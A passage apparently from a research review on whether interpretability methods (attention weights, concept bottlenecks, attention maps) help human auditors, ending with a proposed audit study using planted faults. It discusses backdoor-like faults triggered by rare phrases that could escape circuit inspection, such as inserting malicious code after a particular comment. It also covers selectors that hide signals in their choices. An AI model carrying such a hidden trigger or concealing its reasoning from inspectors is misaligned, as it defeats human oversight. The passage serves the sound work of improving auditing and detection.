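A stricter test of auditing would be to plant a fault in some models and see whether inspectors could find it without knowing what triggers it. Neither Draye and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues ran such a test. The discovery of a weakness in the list-closing circuit is encouraging, but the weakness was in the task the researchers were already studying.

A planted fault would probably be harder to find, because it might affect the model only when a rare phrase appears. A circuit extracted from ordinary prompts keeps the components that matter for those prompts and freezes the rest, which could include those that respond to the phrase. In their survey of this field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and note that components outside it may handle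 unusual cases. An inspector could therefore understand the string-closing circuit completely and still miss a fault that makes the model insert malicious code after a particular comment.

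## Studies of people who use these explanations

A list of selected words or concepts helps an auditor only if the items on it affected the decision and the auditor can work out what they imply. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights show which inputs affected a decision. Studies with human participants have tested whether people can work out what the listed items imply.

### The dispute over attention weights

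Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that turn each word of a text into a hidden vector and average these vectors using soft attention. They kept a trained model's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one test they shuffled the weights at random, and in another they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction.

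They found such alternatives for many texts and concluded that a heat map of the weights does not show why a model gave its answer. The weights also agreed only weakly with a measure of how sensitive the prediction was to each word. On film reviews the rank correlation was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that does not mix information between words. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. When a patient had diabetes, a few words clearly indicated it, and moving the weight off them changed the answer.

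Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a real model has one trained component that computes the weights for every text, so a set of weights found separately for each text is not a model. They also checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving all words equal weight. The score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task is a poor test of claims about attention.

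They then trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word separately. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

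| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights evidently pick out informative words, though the different weights did just as well on a fourth task, telling two kinds of anaemia apart. Even if a word is informative about the task, this model may not have relied on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and they agree that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

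The same problem occurs in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 both when it avoided the word and when it used it, so an inspector could not have used the attention weights to tell which had happened.

### What exact zeros leave open

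Jain and Wallace suggested hard attention as a remedy, because the selected inputs are then responsible for the output "by construction". Unselected items get a weight of exactly zero, so they cannot affect the output while the selection stays the same. The explanation is still not unique, because a review that contains both "waste" and "awful" might get the same answer from either word.

They also apply to what the attention layer reads, which is usually not the input itself. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers with an attention function that produces exact zeros. They measured how evenly the input words influenced each hidden vector, on a scale from 0 (one word only) to 1 (all words equally). The averages for the sparse models ranged from 0.46 to 0.91, so a short list of vectors did not correspond to a short list of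 words. On film reviews, sparser attention agreed less with the measured importance of the words. The researchers also conclude that sparser attention spreads influence over more words, but the correlations they report for this seem to have the wrong sign.

Even if the model selects words directly, the selector may encode its own prediction in the words it chooses, as L2X did with pixels. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a hypothetical selector that passes on one word of a positive review and two of a negative one.

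Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes in real models. They trained a separate network to guess a model's answer from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it correctly guessed 69% of the verdicts of one model whose selector and predictor had trained together, and 54% for a model whose parts had trained separately. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions, because negative reviews might put their telling words in different places than positive ones.

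A selector can also mislead without using a code. In another of their examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector could reach a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. A reader would see a sensible reason for the verdict but couldn't tell that the selector had based it on "Iran".

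### How many concepts people can handle

Concept models avoid some of these problems by giving the inspector named concepts, but the inspector then has to recognise them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 people recruited online. Three groups saw photographs of scenes and ticked which concepts were present, from lists of 8, 16 and 32 respectively. Their ticks were used to compute a score for each of four possible answers, and the highest-scoring answer counted as their prediction of the model's answer. A fourth group saw ten example images for each answer instead of a concept list.

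| Explanation | Median seconds per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60% |

Chance is 25%, so all four groups learned something. But participants took more time with longer lists and predicted no better, and the lead over example images is small compared with the differences between participants. The study used only images for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the model's answer, so every wrong prediction in the concept groups came from misjudged concepts. In a separate question, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, while Koh and colleagues' bird classifier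 has 112.

### What people do with editable concepts

Most of the correction experiments in earlier sections used a program that looked up the true concept values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Jack Furby and colleagues, people made the corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with the help of a concept model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. The participants were right 78% of the time, but nobody worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. The participants' edits generally made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis.

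Participants agreed with the model's original answer in 82% of the cases where they edited no concepts, compared with 66% of the cases where they made edits. Furby and colleagues think this suggests that editing protects against excessive trust, because 66% is close to the model's true accuracy. It is at least as likely that doubt led to the edits, since a dermatologist who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to edit the concepts behind it.

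In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a concept model. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. The accurate model's advice was right 99% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it. Letting players edit the concepts brought no significant further gain, but each group had only 13 people, too few to measure a modest benefit. About two-thirds of the edits looked like exploration instead of correction, with players moving a slider part of the way or changing the same concept repeatedly, and an auditor might well use the tool the same way.

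Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 participants across two studies. In one study, people tried to spot fraudulent emails, and in the other, they tried to tell apart two species of sparrow. The models used only six concepts. Each participant judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight. The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent.

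| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

Bogani and colleagues state in their abstract that people can be more accurate with help from a concept model than with help from a model that isn't interpretable. Neither study found a significant overall gain over showing the answer alone when everyone was analyzed in their randomly assigned group. The claim depends on a result from the sparrow study, where excluding the 35% of people who never edited a concept raised accuracy with editable concepts to 86%. People who choose to edit may simply be more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, but care might matter more on an unfamiliar task.

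The result most relevant to auditing is that when the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This difference was only just significant. In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had chosen photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible.

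Overall trust in the model did not differ between the groups. But participants who had edited concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its errors.

### Selected patches and attention maps

People shown image regions instead of concepts as explanations often accept wrong answers. In *HIVE* (2021), a set of studies with nearly 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Asked to pick the correct prediction from four, each with its explanation, they were right 40% of the time. The methods included heat maps and models that compare parts of an image with stored examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid how strongly each example had matched, so participants didn't see how the model decides.

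Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, tested a bird classifier that divides a photograph into 49 patches and compares them with training images. Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning judged whether the classifier's predictions were right, and half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants saw a fixed explanation, while others could choose which patches the model used and see how its prediction changed.

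Letting users choose patches made almost no difference. Accuracy was 73% with fixed explanations and 74% with interactive ones, and both groups accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions. When the model gave the same wrong answer after the user changed the patches, users rejected it only 53% of the time. They seem to have taken the model's consistency as a sign that it was right. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the birds were too easy to find for a choice of patches to help much.

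Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw a map highlighting the areas that mattered to the agent, bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither.

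### Comparing agents with human gaze

Researchers can also compare an agent's attention map with where people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, did this for ordinary agents in six Atari games. They blurred one small area of the screen at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. They correlated the resulting map with a human gaze map predicted by a network trained on expert players' eye-tracking data.

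The average correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. A network with random weights already had about half of the final correlation, because untrained networks and people both respond to conspicuous objects. Agents scored higher as their maps became more like human gaze, but scores and similarity both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

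Even when a map highlights the same places people look, it also doesn't show how the agent uses what is there. In the Pong case, maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles would agree well with human gaze, but the agent based its moves on its opponent's paddle.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that something is wrong. People can attend to an object without looking at it, as Guo and colleagues note, and an agent receives the whole screen at once. The maps can also omit information the agent uses. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced the blurring method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* and found that a strong Pong agent's map often showed little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. The method blurs only the current frame, but the agent has a memory, so it could rely heavily on the ball's position in earlier frames without the ball appearing on the map.

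Changing an object and recording the agent's next action is more informative. This also applies to hard attention, since the patch agent may select patches that show fireballs without using them to choose its action.

### What a fair audit test needs

Greydanus and colleagues also ran a small version of such a test. They planted a fault by adding "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed which action a strong agent would choose. An agent trained with these hints could follow them without learning the game. Non-experts judged this agent and a normal one before and after seeing attention maps, and were better at detecting the fault afterwards. But judging the agents a second time may have helped by itself, and attention to a strip of meaningless pixels is easy to recognise as a fault. A shortcut that relies on an ordinary object, like the paddle in Pong, is much harder to spot.

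None of the studies above compares a bottleneck with an ordinary model on planted faults. A fair comparison could work like this:

1. Researchers train bottleneck models and ordinary models on the same data, with similar accuracy. They plant faults in half of each kind. Some faults should use a selected item or named concept, and others should work through the selector, leakage or a bypass.
2. They assign auditors to models at random, without revealing which models are faulty or what triggers the faults. Auditors will see what type of explanation they have, but the people who score their reports need not know it.
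3. Auditors of ordinary models get the best available after-the-fact explanation. Another group gets only the model's answers and confidence scores. Everyone has the same amount of time.
4. Auditors report any fault they find, then predict how the model will respond to new inputs, including some that trigger the fault.

The group with confidence scores matters because the scores can be surprisingly useful. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021), they helped people more than any visual explanation on the hardest images, photographs of dogs altered to fool the classifier.

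Studies have to count false alarms against auditors. An auditor who flags 80% of the faulty models and 60% of the sound ones has learned less about which models are faulty than one who flags 50% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones.

The prediction task needs cases where the model's answer is not simply the correct one. If a model is right 80% of the time, an auditor who knows the subject can predict 80% of its answers without understanding the model at all. Auditors could instead state the probability $p$ that a given change to the input will change the answer, and receive a penalty of

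$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 when the answer changes and 0.81 when it doesn't, while 0.5 always costs 0.25. Auditors minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) applied a similar principle in a study of skin-lesion classification, paying participants a bonus for accurate estimates of the quality of predictions and not for high or low trust.

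The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who never use the tool, since real auditors may not use it either. The groups also have to be large. If each auditor examines one faulty model, a study needs about 170 auditors per group to have an 80% chance of a significant result when the tool raises the success rate from 50% to 65%. Furby and colleagues had 12 dermatology participants in total.
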